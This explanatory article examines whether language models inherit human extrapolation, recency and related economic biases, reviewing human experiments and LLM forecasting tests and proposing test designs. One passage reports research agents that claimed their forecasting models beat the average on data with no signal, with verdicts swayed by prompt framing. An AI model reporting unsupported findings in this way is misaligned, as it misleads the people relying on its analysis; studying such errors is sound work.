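# Human Extrapolation and Recency Biases in Language Model Agents That Make Economic Decisions

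## The human biases and what it means for a model to share them

Behavioural economics studies how people's forecasts and choices depart, regularly and in a known direction, from what statistics or consistent choice would recommend. Investors tend to project recent trends too far forward, overrate their own accuracy, and sell winning investments sooner than losing ones. Language models, the text-predicting programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make some of these forecasts and choices too. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey by the investment site Motley Fool in which two-thirds of the people who used generative AI said they had consulted ChatGPT on an investment decision.

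Suppose a stock has risen by 4%, 5% and 6% over three successive months, and a private investor and a language model, both given those figures, forecast 6% for the fourth month. For this to show that the model has picked up an investor's bias, three things would have to be true. The forecast would have to be wrong, or at least wrong on average over many such stocks, which depends on how stock returns behave. People would have to make the same mistake in the same direction. And the mistake would have to come from the human writing on which the model trained, and not from, say, 6% being the last number in the question.

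### Extrapolation

Extrapolation bias means forecasting that a recent trend will continue more strongly than the data justify. In *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, Greenwood and Shleifer (2014) collected six surveys of what investors, chief financial officers and newsletter writers expected of the US stock market between 1963 and 2011. One, a Gallup poll, asked individual investors how optimistic they were about the next twelve months. For some years it also asked for a percentage return, which Greenwood and Shleifer used to convert optimism into a forecast for the whole period. The implied forecast peaked at 14.27% in January 2000, just before the dot-com crash, and bottomed at 3.9% in February 2009, near the low of the financial crisis. The past year's stock return explained 61% of the variation in the Gallup series, but only 13% for chief financial officers and almost none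 in the survey run by the economist Robert Shiller, so the strength of the effect depends a good deal on who is surveyed and how.

Shleifer (2019), in *The Return of Survey Expectations*, reports that the correlation between the Gallup forecast and the market's return over the following year is negative, though not statistically significant. Investors expected higher returns after good years, but on average returns were lower than they expected.

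Closely related is recency bias: giving the latest observations more weight than their real predictive value. The cleanest field evidence comes from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by how they thought each would do over the coming week. Da, Huang and Jin (2020), in *Extrapolative beliefs in the cross-section*, analysed 1,396 of these contests from 2016 and 2017 and summarised the rankings with a formula of this kind:

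$$\text{expected return} = \lambda_0 + \lambda_1\,(R_t + \lambda_2 R_{t-1} + \lambda_2^2 R_{t-2} + \dots)$$

Here R is a stock's weekly return, λ₁ measures how strongly people respond to past returns, and λ₂ measures how slowly the weight on older returns fades. People extrapolate most when λ₁ is high and λ₂ is low. In the contests, participants gave a return from four weeks back about 9% as much weight as the latest one. They put more weight on losses than on gains, and financial professionals extrapolated less than amateurs. The stocks the crowd ranked highest later did worse. Buying the low-ranked stocks and selling the high-ranked ones earned about 18% a year after adjustment for the standard risk factors.

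Survey and contest data share a weakness, which is that nobody knows exactly what information the forecasters had or what process generated the returns. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, got round this by making up the series themselves. Each participant saw 40 past values of a random series and then forecast it for another 40 rounds. The series followed the rule

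$$x_t = \mu + \rho\,x_{t-1} + \epsilon_t$$

with μ set to zero and ε a random shock. The number ρ is the persistence of the series: the share of its present distance from its average that one should expect to remain in the next period. From people's forecasts one can work backwards to their perceived persistence, the ρ that their predictions imply, and compare it with the true one. When the true ρ was 0.6, perceived persistence was 0.85. When it was 0, so that each value said nothing about the next, perceived persistence was still 0.45.

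Suppose the latest value is 50 and the average is 0. With ρ at 0.6 the right forecast is 30, and people would give about 42. With ρ at 0 the right forecast is 0, and people would give about 22. Not knowing ρ does not explain this error, because forty values of such a series are enough to estimate ρ with a standard error of about 0.16, and estimation errors would fall on both sides of the true value. MIT students who understood this type of process made the same error. The error also grew as people forecast further ahead, which is one of the three main facts Afrouzi and colleagues (2023) report in the published version.

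### Why a benchmark matters

When ρ is 1, the series is a random walk, and the best forecast is its latest value. People in the experiment did well in this case, with a perceived persistence close to 1. Always forecasting the latest value is therefore optimal for one series but badly wrong for another. Extrapolation is an error only relative to a rational benchmark, which is the forecast implied by the known process or, if the process is unknown, by the best statistical estimate of it.

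The correct forecast for real stocks is hard to pin down because it depends on the horizon. Chen and colleagues note that individual returns tend to reverse over the following week or month, so last week's winners are a poor bet. Over several months, however, past winners have tended to keep winning, a pattern known as momentum. An investor who expects a stock that has risen for three months to do somewhat better than average in the fourth may therefore be right, but expecting another 6% is harder to justify. Professional analysts' forecasts are also partly right but too extreme. Shleifer reports that the tenth of companies for which analysts forecast the fastest long-term earnings growth does contain more future Googles than the rest of the market, but not nearly as many as the analysts think. Between 1981 and 2015, shares in that group returned 3% on average in the following year, against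 15% for the tenth with the lowest forecasts.

Where no one knows the true process, economists often look at revisions instead. Overreaction means revising a forecast too far after news, so that disappointments follow upward revisions. With F_t for the forecast made at time t of a value h periods ahead, the test is the regression

$$x_{t+h} - F_t x_{t+h} = a + b\,(F_t x_{t+h} - F_{t-1} x_{t+h}) + \text{noise}$$

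and a negative b indicates overreaction. It does not always come out negative. In stock analysts' forecasts of company sales, Afrouzi and colleagues found that most firms showed the opposite, underreaction. Human forecasters, then, do not have one fixed fault that a model could copy everywhere. Even where people clearly overreact, economists disagree about the reason. Afrouzi and colleagues blame the effort of using older information: overreaction shrank when they drew a line at zero on the screen, or made people click on the value from ten periods earlier before forecasting. Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025), in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, designed an experiment to compare three other accounts, among them plain misjudgement of persistence.

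### Overconfidence and the disposition effect

Overconfidence means claiming more precision or accuracy than the results support. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy showed that researchers had used the word for three different things: overestimating one's own performance, overrating it relative to other people's, and being too sure that one's beliefs are exact. One can occur without another. On hard tasks, for example, people overestimate how well they did but believe that others did better.

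Excessive precision is usually the most harmful kind of overconfidence for forecasters, and it is easy to measure. Researchers can ask for ranges that should contain the outcome 80% of the time, then count how often they do. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey did this in *Managerial Miscalibration* with more than 13,300 stock market forecasts that company executives had given over ten years. The market's return fell inside the executives' 80% ranges 36% of the time.

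The disposition effect is the tendency to sell investments showing a gain sooner than those showing a loss. Shefrin and Statman (1985) named it in *The Disposition to Sell Winners Too Early and Ride Losers Too Long*. Tax gives investors a reason to do the reverse, since a realised loss usually lowers the bill. Odean (1998), in *Are investors reluctant to realize their losses?*, checked the trading records of 10,000 accounts at a large discount broker and found a strong preference for selling winners. Portfolio rebalancing and the trading costs of low-priced shares did not seem to explain this preference, and the later performance of the shares did not justify it. Other researchers have since found the pattern in many countries, in housing and cryptocurrencies as well as shares. The effect also applies to buying. Barber, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Mired in Losses*, found that clients of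 a Chinese broker bought a recommended stock on the day of the recommendation 6.3% of the time, and the rate was about four percentage points lower for clients whose holdings were all showing losses.

### Beliefs, preferences and three kinds of answer

The reasons people hold on to losing investments are less settled than the fact that they do. One explanation, based on preferences, is that admitting a loss hurts. Another, based on beliefs, is that investors expect today's losers to recover and soon overtake today's winners, as CFA Institute (1999) sets out in its summary of Odean's study. The trading record looks much the same under either explanation. *Are Investors Really Reluctant to Realize their Losses?* (Ben-David and Hirshleifer, 2011) found that over short holding periods investors were much more likely to sell big losers than small ones, and saw little sign of a jump in selling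 as a position moved from loss to profit. These findings are hard to explain by a simple dislike of realising losses. But the belief explanation is also puzzling, because an investor who expects losers to recover is doing the reverse of extrapolating.

A belief bias is an error about what will happen, such as extrapolation or overconfidence. Anchoring, which means letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate or offer towards it, is also a belief bias. A preference bias leads someone to choose inconsistently given what they expect. Loss aversion, which means weighing a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, is one example. For a language model, "belief" can only be shorthand for the forecast it gives and "preference" for the option it picks. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a firm can replace a model's bad forecasts with statistical ones, but this won't correct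 bad choices based on good forecasts.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a pure preference bias with a pair of questions from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the first, you receive 1,000 dollars and must choose between a sure 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more. Most people take the sure 500. In the second, you receive 2,000 dollars and must choose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Most people gamble. In both questions, the sure option leaves you 1,500 dollars richer, and the gamble leaves you either 1,000 or 2,000 richer with equal odds. Because the questions state the odds, the change in choice comes from describing the outcomes as gains or losses, not from beliefs about how likely they are.

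Bini and colleagues put questions like this to language models and classify each answer as rational, human-like or other. Taking the sure option both times counts as rational. Taking the sure gain but gambling when facing a loss counts as human-like, because most people do that. The researchers ask each question 100 times, so a model's result is the share of its answers in each class.

The scheme is useful mainly because it has a third class, "other". A model's answers can be neither rational nor human-like, and a right-or-wrong score would not distinguish these from human-like errors. But the labels rest on assumptions. Bini and colleagues treat the rational chooser as risk-averse, so a respondent who gambles both times is labelled "other", even though that respondent is consistent and simply likes risk. "Human-like" also means the most common human answer, which a sizeable minority of people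 may not give.

### How a language model comes to give an answer

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run text through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The text is split into small pieces called tokens, and Meta used over 15 trillion of them for its Llama 3 models. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, it minimises the average of −log p(next token | all tokens so far). This formula does not favour true sentences over common ones. The text includes both excited commentary on rising shares and academic papers showing that short-run gains reverse, and Chen and colleagues could not predict which would have more influence on a model's forecasts.

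A pretrained model continues text. To make it answer questions helpfully, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples to change its parameters. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers, developers fit a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and they then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the second model. Some developers add feedback from other AI systems; Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models partly against written principles. Fine-tuning gives human judgement a second way to influence the model, because a rater who finds the sure 500 dollars the sensible choice will tend to reward a model that picks it.

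A prompt is the text, and now often the images, that a user or program sends to the model. The model produces its reply one token at a time by drawing from its probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The same question can therefore get different answers, which is why Bini and colleagues ask it 100 times. Models can also show a position effect, giving extra weight to whatever comes last (or first) in the prompt, regardless of its date. In a list of returns that runs from oldest to newest, the most recent return is also the last item, so a tester who never changes the order cannot tell recency bias from a position effect.

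An agent is a language model that takes actions such as placing orders or making offers, often over many steps. At each step, ordinary software sends the model a prompt with prices and holdings, reads an order out of the reply, executes it, and puts the result into the next prompt. The agent's information comes largely from these prompts. An investor usually knows what she paid for a share, but an agent whose prompt contains neither the purchase price nor the trading history has no gain or loss to react to, so it cannot show a disposition effect, whatever the model's training.

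### What inheriting a bias would require

The weakest requirement for sharing a human bias is that the model errs in the same direction as people. A wrong forecast is either too high or too low, so a model with an unrelated fault would still meet this requirement about half the time.

A model's error is much stronger evidence of a shared bias if it grows and shrinks under the same conditions as the human error. Human overreaction is stronger for less persistent series and for longer horizons, and people in the ranking contests gave losses more weight than gains. It would be hard to attribute a match on all of these patterns to coincidence. Partial matches are common. For example, the GPT-4o model that Chen and colleagues tested extrapolated like people, but it gave extra weight to recent gains, whereas people give it to recent losses. Even a full match on persistence has a simpler explanation,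 because any forecaster that assumes most series are fairly persistent, and adjusts too little to the one at hand, will overshoot most when the series has no persistence (ρ = 0).

The last requirement is that the bias come from human-made data, either the pretraining text or the raters' judgements. The bias does not have to work in the model as it works in people, and often it could not. If people overreact because older values take effort to recall, that explanation does not directly apply to a model with all 40 values in its prompt. Chen and colleagues state that their results do not show models replicating human thought. A model could instead learn the bias from patterns it left in people's writing. Showing this takes experiments on the training itself, because we cannot tell from the answers alone whether the bias came from human writing or from a position effect or some other quirk of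 how the model works.

The size of a model's errors is enough to decide whether to trust its forecasts. The cause of the errors matters for choosing a remedy and for finding other errors. If they come from people, fifty years of experiments on people are a fair guide to the tasks on which the model will fail next. Otherwise, testers have to start from the model's own mistakes.

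## Testing a model's forecasts on simulated number series

The cleanest test of extrapolation uses a simulated series, because the tester knows the right forecast and the model cannot have seen the outcome in its training text. Afrouzi and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with people, and several groups have since run versions of it with language models.

Each series follows the rule used in the human experiment, with the average set to zero: x_{t+1} = ρ·x_t + ε_{t+1}, where the shock ε is a normal random number with a standard deviation of 20. The tester picks a ρ between 0 and 1, generates a series, shows the model 40 past values, and asks for the next two. The tester then reveals the next value and asks again, for as many rounds as the budget allows. Each value therefore gets two forecasts, one made two periods ahead and one made one period ahead.

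Suppose ρ is 0.4 and the latest value is 50. The right forecasts are 20 for the next value and 8 for the one after, because 40% of the distance from the average remains after each step. A forecaster who perceives a persistence of 0.7 would forecast 35 and 24.5. The model is not given ρ, so the tester should also compute the forecasts implied by an ordinary least-squares estimate of ρ from the same 40 values. Such estimates tend to be slightly too low.

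For ρ below 1, the values settle into a distribution with a standard deviation of 20/√(1−ρ²), which is 20 when ρ is 0 and about 33 when ρ is 0.8. The tester should draw the starting value from this distribution, because a series that starts far outside its usual range spends its early periods moving back towards the average, which shows the model an unintended trend. When calculating the uncertainty of the results, the tester should treat each series, rather than each forecast, as one observation, because successive rounds on one series share nearly all their data.

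### Two measures of the error

The simplest measure is perceived persistence, the slope of a line fitted to the one-step forecasts plotted against the latest values. A forecaster who predicts 35 after 50, 7 after 10 and −14 after −20 has a slope of 0.7.

The other measure is b, the slope from regressing forecast errors on forecast revisions, here for one-step forecasts. Suppose again that ρ is 0.4, and that the previous value was 0 and the latest is 50. The forecaster who perceives ρ as 0.7 forecast 0 a period ago and now forecasts 35, a revision of +35. The outcome will be 20 on average, so the expected error is −15. The upward revision is followed by a negative error on average, so over many such cases b is negative.

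How negative depends on ρ and on the perceived persistence, r. The one-step forecast is r·x_t. The two-step forecast of the same value, made a period earlier, was r²·x_{t−1}. So

$$\text{error} = (\rho - r)\,x_t + \epsilon_{t+1}, \qquad \text{revision} = r\,(x_t - r\,x_{t-1})$$

A regression slope is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the one on the right-hand side. Let V be the variance of the series. Neighbouring values have a covariance of ρV, and the new shock is unrelated to both of them. The covariance of error and revision is then r(ρ−r)(1−ρr)V, and the variance of the revision is r²(1+r²−2ρr)V. Dividing gives, for ρ below 1,

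$$b = \frac{(\rho - r)(1 - \rho r)}{r\,(1 + r^2 - 2\rho r)}$$

With ρ at 0.4 and r at 0.7, b is −0.216/0.651, or about −0.33. Because b has the same sign as ρ − r, it works well as a test of direction. It is negative when the forecaster overstates persistence and positive when the forecaster understates it.

The coefficient b, from regressing forecast errors on forecast revisions, is a poor measure of how large a bias is, especially when the series' true persistence, ρ, is 0. In that case b = −1/(1+r²), where r is the persistence the forecaster perceives, so b moves closer to zero as the mistake grows. A forecaster who is almost right, with r at 0.05, gets a b of nearly −1. One who perceives 0.45, as people did in the experiment of Afrouzi and colleagues, gets −0.83. One who simply repeats the latest value makes the largest mistake of the three and gets −0.5. A perfect forecaster always predicts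 0 and never revises, which leaves b undefined. Afrouzi and colleagues warn that as forecasts of a series with little persistence approach the right ones, the revisions approach zero and the estimate of b becomes unreliable. They rely on perceived persistence instead.

Random scatter in one-step forecasts can also push b below zero by itself, because it enters the revision with a plus sign and the error with a minus sign. For example, a program could ignore a series with ρ at 0 and print random numbers as its forecasts. If its one-step and two-step forecasts have the same spread, its b is −0.5, the same as for a forecaster who repeats the latest value.

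### The baseline of Qwen3-32B

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, ran the test on Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that anyone can download and modify. They gave the model the past values as numbers and asked how much the series would change over the next one and two periods. They collected 1,248 pairs of forecasts at each of six levels of ρ. The table compares their estimates of b, before any further training, with the b of a forecaster who always repeats the latest value, which is −(1−ρ)/2 by the formula. It also gives the spread (standard deviation) of the series, of the correct one-step forecasts and of the model's one-step forecasts. The first two spreads follow from the rule itself.

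| True ρ | b, Qwen3-32B | b, repeating the latest value | Spread of the series | Spread of the right forecasts | Spread of Qwen3-32B's forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.50 | 20.0 | 0 | 18.9 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.40 | 20.4 | 4.1 | 21.1 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.30 | 21.8 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.20 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 24.9 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.10 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | −0.260 | 0 | – | – | – |

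The model overreacted at every level of ρ, and each estimate of b is many standard errors below zero. Gao and colleagues stress that b is most negative at ρ = 0 and moves steadily toward zero as ρ rises, the pattern that Afrouzi and colleagues reported for people. The forecaster who repeats the latest value shows an even steeper pattern, so this resemblance is weak evidence of a human-like bias.

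When ρ is 0, the right forecast is always 0, yet Qwen3-32B's forecasts varied almost as much as the series did (a spread of 18.9, against 20). Because the next value is independent of any forecast in this case, the model's typical error works out to about 27.5 (the square root of 20² + 18.9²), compared with 20 for always forecasting 0. At every other level of ρ below 1, the forecasts also varied about as much as the series, as they would if the model mostly repeated the latest value.

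However, the spread gives only an upper limit on perceived persistence. At ρ = 0 that limit is about 0.94, and the true value could be much lower if some of the variation was unrelated to the latest value. The b of −0.456 also doesn't fit any perceived persistence up to 1, because the formula gives −0.5 or lower at ρ = 0. Gao and colleagues do not report the slope of the forecasts on the latest value, which would show how far the model extrapolated.

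The result for the random walk (ρ = 1) is similarly ambiguous. The right forecast there is the latest value, which gives a b of 0, but Qwen3-32B scored −0.26. That score could come from trend-chasing in the ordinary sense, with the model adding about 40% of the latest change to the latest value in both forecasts. It could also come from forecasts that are right on average but scatter around the right answer with a standard deviation of about 15. A tester can separate the two explanations by regressing forecasts on both the latest value and the latest change.

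Qwen3-32B's two-step forecasts are harder to justify than its one-step forecasts. At ρ = 0.6 they should have a spread of 9, because only 36% of a value's distance from the average is expected to remain after two steps. Their spread was 25.6, slightly wider than that of the one-step forecasts. People also overreact more when they forecast further ahead.

### Model size, task or prompt

Bini and colleagues found more favourable results for some models. They generated 100 series for each of the same six levels of ρ and ran five rounds of forecasts on each. They showed the data as a chart, as in the human experiment, kept the whole conversation in the prompt, and told the model that the series was a "stable random process". They estimated perceived persistence directly. For GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the large models of 2023 and 2024, the estimate was close to the true ρ at every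 level. For GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Bini and colleagues class as the smaller versions, it was well above the true ρ, and the gap was widest at low ρ.

Since all six models saw the same series, charts and wording, the difference must come from the models. Size is an obvious possible explanation. Qwen3-32B would fit it, since unofficial estimates put Haiku and Flash at 20 to 30 billion parameters and the large models at around a trillion. But OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o. GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4 and scores higher on MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge (88.7 against 86.5). A better exam score evidently does not guarantee better forecasts of a number series.

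The large models also lost their advantage when Bini and colleagues asked for the value five periods ahead instead of one. All three overstated persistence, again most at low ρ. This finding needs some care because perceived persistence at five steps is the fifth root of the fitted slope. If ρ is 0 and the latest value is 50, a forecast of 1.5 instead of 0 is a trivial error, but its slope of 0.03 has a fifth root of about 0.5, which looks like a serious bias on a chart. For longer horizons, testers should report the slope, or the error in the units of the series, alongside the root.

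In another variant, Bini and colleagues told the large models that the series followed a fixed and stationary process of the form above, with ρ somewhere between 0 and 1. This made the models' one-step forecasts more biased, but the same description did not change people's forecasts.

Chen and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the series reverses. They simulated histories of twelve monthly returns, matched to the average and volatility of the US stock market in the preceding twelve months, and varied the autocorrelation (ρ) from −0.9 to 0.9 in seven steps. At −0.9, a month well above average is usually followed by one well below it. They gave GPT-4o the twelve returns and asked whether the stock market would rise, stay the same or fall over the next six months. They scored these answers 1, 0 and −1 and regressed the scores on the twelve returns, using 1,164 simulated histories at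 each level of autocorrelation.

GPT-4o's weight on the latest return hardly changed with the autocorrelation, from 6.6 at 0.9 to 6.4 at zero and 5.9 at −0.9. A weight of 6.4 means that raising the latest month's return by five percentage points raises the average answer by about 0.32. The weight should have varied much more, because if the latest return is one point above average, the total return over the next six months should be about 4.2 points above average at 0.9, average at zero, and about 0.2 points below average at −0.9.

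Putting positive weight on past returns can be justified, because a forecaster who has only twelve returns must estimate the average from them. But when autocorrelation is zero, all twelve months should get equal weight, and GPT-4o gave the latest almost four times as much as the oldest. At −0.9, the latest return should get less weight than any other, and GPT-4o gave it the most. Twelve values are enough to tell an autocorrelation of −0.9 from one of zero, so the reversal was not hard to detect.

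Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o, like people, overreacts more when a series is less persistent. The gap between the model's response and the correct response widens as persistence falls, but only because the correct response changes while the model's stays the same. People adjust their responses, though too little, whereas this evidence suggests that GPT-4o followed something closer to a fixed rule.

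*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested language models on a third kind of task, taken from an earlier experiment in which people forecast the next day's demand for a product. When demand was stable, the correct weight on the latest figure was 0, and people gave it 0.59. When demand was unstable, the correct weight was 0.94, and people gave it 0.89. The models erred in the same directions but reacted less to the latest figure than people did, so their forecasts were closer to the correct ones than people's when demand was stable and further from them when it was unstable. Across the paper's single-person experiments, GPT-4 and Qwen-72B came closest to the human answers, which doesn't fit well with the idea that larger models are simply more rational.

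The three studies that used simulated series also differ in almost every part of their design. Bini and colleagues showed the models charts, Gao and colleagues gave them 40 numbers, and Chen and colleagues gave them twelve returns with a question about the stock market. The answers were values, changes and a choice among three options. The choice of model clearly matters when the set-up is fixed, but horizon and wording matter too, so model size alone cannot explain the differences between the studies. When Chen and colleagues asked their market question about real returns, larger and later models, including o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro, extrapolated much as GPT-4o did. An experiment could separate the effects of size, horizon and wording by giving the same series to a small and a large model from one family, with one-step and five-step horizons and neutral and stock-market wording, in every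 combination.

### Reasoning models and agents that can run code

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and the many agents that can run code could in principle estimate ρ from the 40 values and multiply by it to make the forecast. Extrapolation should then disappear. Qwen3-32B can answer with or without written working, and Gao and colleagues do not say which setting they used, so their baseline may not apply to the other one.

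A model that can run the calculation may still draw the wrong conclusion. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave simulated monthly returns to agents built on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and Qwen3-32B. Each agent had 700 months of data, eight candidate predictors and a programming environment, and had to say whether its own forecasting model would beat the historical average. In 110 of the samples, nothing predicted returns. Opus still reported that its model would beat the average in 34% of them, Sol in 16%, Terra in 44% and Qwen3-32B in 35%. A conventional regression test, adjusted for the number of predictors it tried, wrongly found predictability in 8%.

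This is a different fault from extrapolation, since an agent can find a spurious pattern without projecting a trend. But it does show how agents can still make errors when arithmetic is no longer an obstacle. The agents decided for themselves how much evidence was enough, and they accepted too little. Opus and Terra also detected real but weak predictors more often than the regression test did. However, when Liu loosened the test until it gave as many false alarms as each agent, none of the three commercial agents had a clear advantage. Qwen3-32B's verdicts barely depended on the data. It predicted a win in 40% of the comparable samples with no signal and in 44% of those with the strongest signal.

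Wording also had a large effect in a separate set of simulations, where Opus gave positive verdicts 61% of the time when told that earlier research had found a genuine signal, and 32% when told that success was very unlikely. For a 2026 model, a tester should therefore run the series test with an immediate answer, with written reasoning and with code, using the exact wording that the deployed agent will receive. An agent that forecasts well with code may go back to repeating the latest value when it answers a quick question without code.

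### Levels, charts and the order of the data

Several features of the prompt can produce an apparent bias or hide a real one, including whether it asks for the next value or for the change. Gao and colleagues asked for changes because people looking at a chart seem to start from the latest point and judge the next movement. But suppose a model tends to give half the correct number, whichever question it is asked. With ρ at 0.4 and a latest value of 50, the correct level is 20 and the correct change is −30. Asked for the level, the model answers 10, which implies a perceived persistence of 0.2. Asked for the change, it answers −15, which implies a forecast of 35 and a perceived persistence of 0.7. The same tendency looks like underreaction when the prompt asks for the level and overreaction when it asks for the change. A tester should ask both questions about the same series, and should trust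 a finding of extrapolation more if it appears in both formats.

A model that forecasts from a chart can misread the height of the latest point. This adds scatter to its forecasts, and scatter alone makes b negative. Perceived persistence is less affected, because random misreadings add noise around the fitted line without biasing its slope. The kind of chart also matters. Chen and colleagues took about 500 randomly chosen pairs of a stock and a month and showed GPT-4o the previous year either as a line of prices or as bars of monthly returns. Its forecasts for the next month were 1.76 percentage points higher with return bars, although the underlying history was identical. People, by contrast, become more pessimistic when shown return bars. A model's result on one kind of chart is therefore weak evidence of how it would forecast from another kind, or from a plain list of numbers.

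Of these problems, the order of the data is the most serious obstacle to calling the error a recency bias. The tests by Gao and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues listed the numbers from oldest to newest, so the error could be a recency bias or an effect of the numbers' position in the list.

Reversing the list separates the effect of a value's recency from the effect of its position in the prompt. The tester labels each value with its period, from 1 to 40, prints the same series once from oldest to newest and once from newest to oldest, and asks for the value in period 41 each time. The question should ask for the value itself and not the change from the latest value, because to forecast a change, the model would first have to find the latest value. If the persistence ρ is below 1, the simulated series has the same statistical properties backwards as forwards, so the model can tell which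 end is recent only from the labels.

Suppose ρ is 0.4, the value in period 1 is −30 and the value in period 40 is 50. The correct forecast is 20 whether the list is in normal or reversed order. A model that forecasts 35 for both lists has a recency bias, because it overweights the latest period wherever that period appears. If it instead forecasts 35 for the normal list and −21 for the reversed one, it has multiplied the last number printed by 0.7 both times, and its error is a position effect. A model that overweights the first number printed would make its worst errors on the normal list.

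Real answers will be noisier than this, so the tester needs many series and a regression for each order:

$$F = c + w_{40}\,x_{40} + w_{1}\,x_{1} + \text{noise}$$

The correct weights are ρ on period 40 and zero on period 1, whichever way the list runs. If the model puts weight on period 1 only when it is listed last, that weight is a position effect. If the weight on period 40 still exceeds ρ when it is listed first, the excess is recency bias, unless the model also favours first items. Printing the labelled periods in random order checks for that. It also helps to ask the model, in a separate prompt, which value belongs to period 40. If it answers wrongly for the reversed list, it has misread the labels, and the forecasts can't be used to judge how it weighs old and new information.

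## Testing a model's forecasts of stock returns

Real stock returns lack both advantages of a simulated series. The tester has to estimate from past data how much last month's return should count in a forecast of next month's, and that estimate has its own error. The model's training text may also have included the returns it is asked to forecast.

### What past returns predict

Stock returns tend to reverse over a week or a month. Chen and colleagues cite two 1990 studies, by Jegadeesh and by Lehmann, that found significant profits from betting on this. One common explanation is that a burst of buying pushes a price too high, and the price falls back once the buying stops. Over several months, returns instead show momentum, meaning that past winners tend to keep outperforming other stocks. The usual measure of momentum leaves out the latest month because reversal in that month would obscure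 the effect.

In a forecast one month ahead, the latest month should get a weight of about zero or slightly below, and the eleven months before it should get small positive weights. If stocks that beat the others by 50 percentage points over those eleven months go on to beat them by half a point in the next month, the right weight on each of the eleven months is 0.01. A weight of 0.02 on the return from five months ago may exaggerate a real effect, but no reading of the evidence supports a weight of 0.4 on the latest month.

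The test needs two regressions with the same right-hand side:

$$F_{i,t+1} = a + \beta_0 r_{i,t} + \beta_1 r_{i,t-1} + \dots + \beta_{11} r_{i,t-11} + \text{noise}$$

$$r_{i,t+1} = c + b_0 r_{i,t} + b_1 r_{i,t-1} + \dots + b_{11} r_{i,t-11} + \text{noise}$$

Here F is the model's forecast for stock i and r is the stock's return. Each β measures how much the model's forecast moved with a past return, and the matching b measures how much the later return moved with it. The difference between β and b is the model's error. The b's are hard to estimate because past returns typically explain about 1% of the variation in later returns, so a tester should not rely on any single one.

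### The ranking contests

Chen and colleagues made this comparison with the weekly stock-ranking contests on Forcerank. They used 1,283 contests from February 2016 to December 2017, which covered 200 stocks and had about twelve participants each. For each contest, they gave GPT-4o the last twelve weekly returns of ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank the stocks for the next week. GPT-4o had only these 120 numbers, while the human participants knew the companies' names and could read the news.

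For each of the seven most recent weeks, the table shows the effect of a return ten percentage points higher in that week. The effect on a ranking is in places out of ten, and the effect on the actual return is in percentage points over the following week. The chart column comes from a separate run in which GPT-4o saw each stock's daily prices as a chart instead of numbers.

| Week of the past return | People's ranking | GPT-4o's ranking, from numbers | GPT-4o's ranking, from charts | Actual return, following week |
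|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | +1.26 | +3.88 | +0.63 | +0.12 |
| 1 week earlier | +0.23 | +0.29 | +0.50 | −0.31 |
| 2 weeks earlier | +0.22 | +0.19 | +0.37 | −0.39 |
| 3 weeks earlier | +0.26 | +0.09 | +0.28 | −0.28 |
| 4 weeks earlier | +0.23 | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.08 |
| 5 weeks earlier | +0.23 | +0.21 | +0.21 | +0.31 |
| 6 weeks earlier | +0.15 | −0.04 | +0.25 | +0.53 |

When given the numbers, GPT-4o ranked a stock almost four places higher for ten extra percentage points of return in the latest week, about three times the shift people made. It gave the previous week's return less than a tenth as much weight.

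The rule is even clearer when the past returns are also converted to ranks. GPT-4o more or less sorted the ten stocks by last week's return. In this regression, its forecasts put a weight of 0.91 on a stock's rank in the latest week, 0.07 on its rank a week earlier and at most 0.02 on any other. The twelve past ranks together explained 84% of the variation in its answers.

A shared reliance on last week's ranks accounts for the correlation of 0.28 between GPT-4o's rankings and the crowd's, which Chen and colleagues read as a sign of significant commonality. Last week's ranks had a weight of 0.30 in people's rankings and 0.91 in GPT-4o's. If the two rankings had nothing else in common, their correlation should be about 0.30 × 0.91, or 0.27. The human ranking helps to predict GPT-4o's in a regression on raw returns, but it adds nothing once past ranks replace those returns. The model and the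 crowd both favoured last week's winners, and there is little sign here of any other resemblance.

In these two years, the latest week's return had no reliable relation to the next week's, and the reversal appeared in the three weeks before it. GPT-4o therefore put nearly all its weight on a week that didn't reliably predict returns, which is a milder mistake than expecting returns to continue when they tend to reverse. Chen and colleagues also tested whether the extrapolated part of the rankings predicted losses. After they controlled for company size and other characteristics, each extra place went with a return about 0.01 percentage points a day lower, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect was significant when the prompt included 24 weeks of returns, but it was much weaker in both versions without the controls. The evidence that GPT-4o's rankings had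 no value is therefore stronger than the evidence that following them would have lost money.

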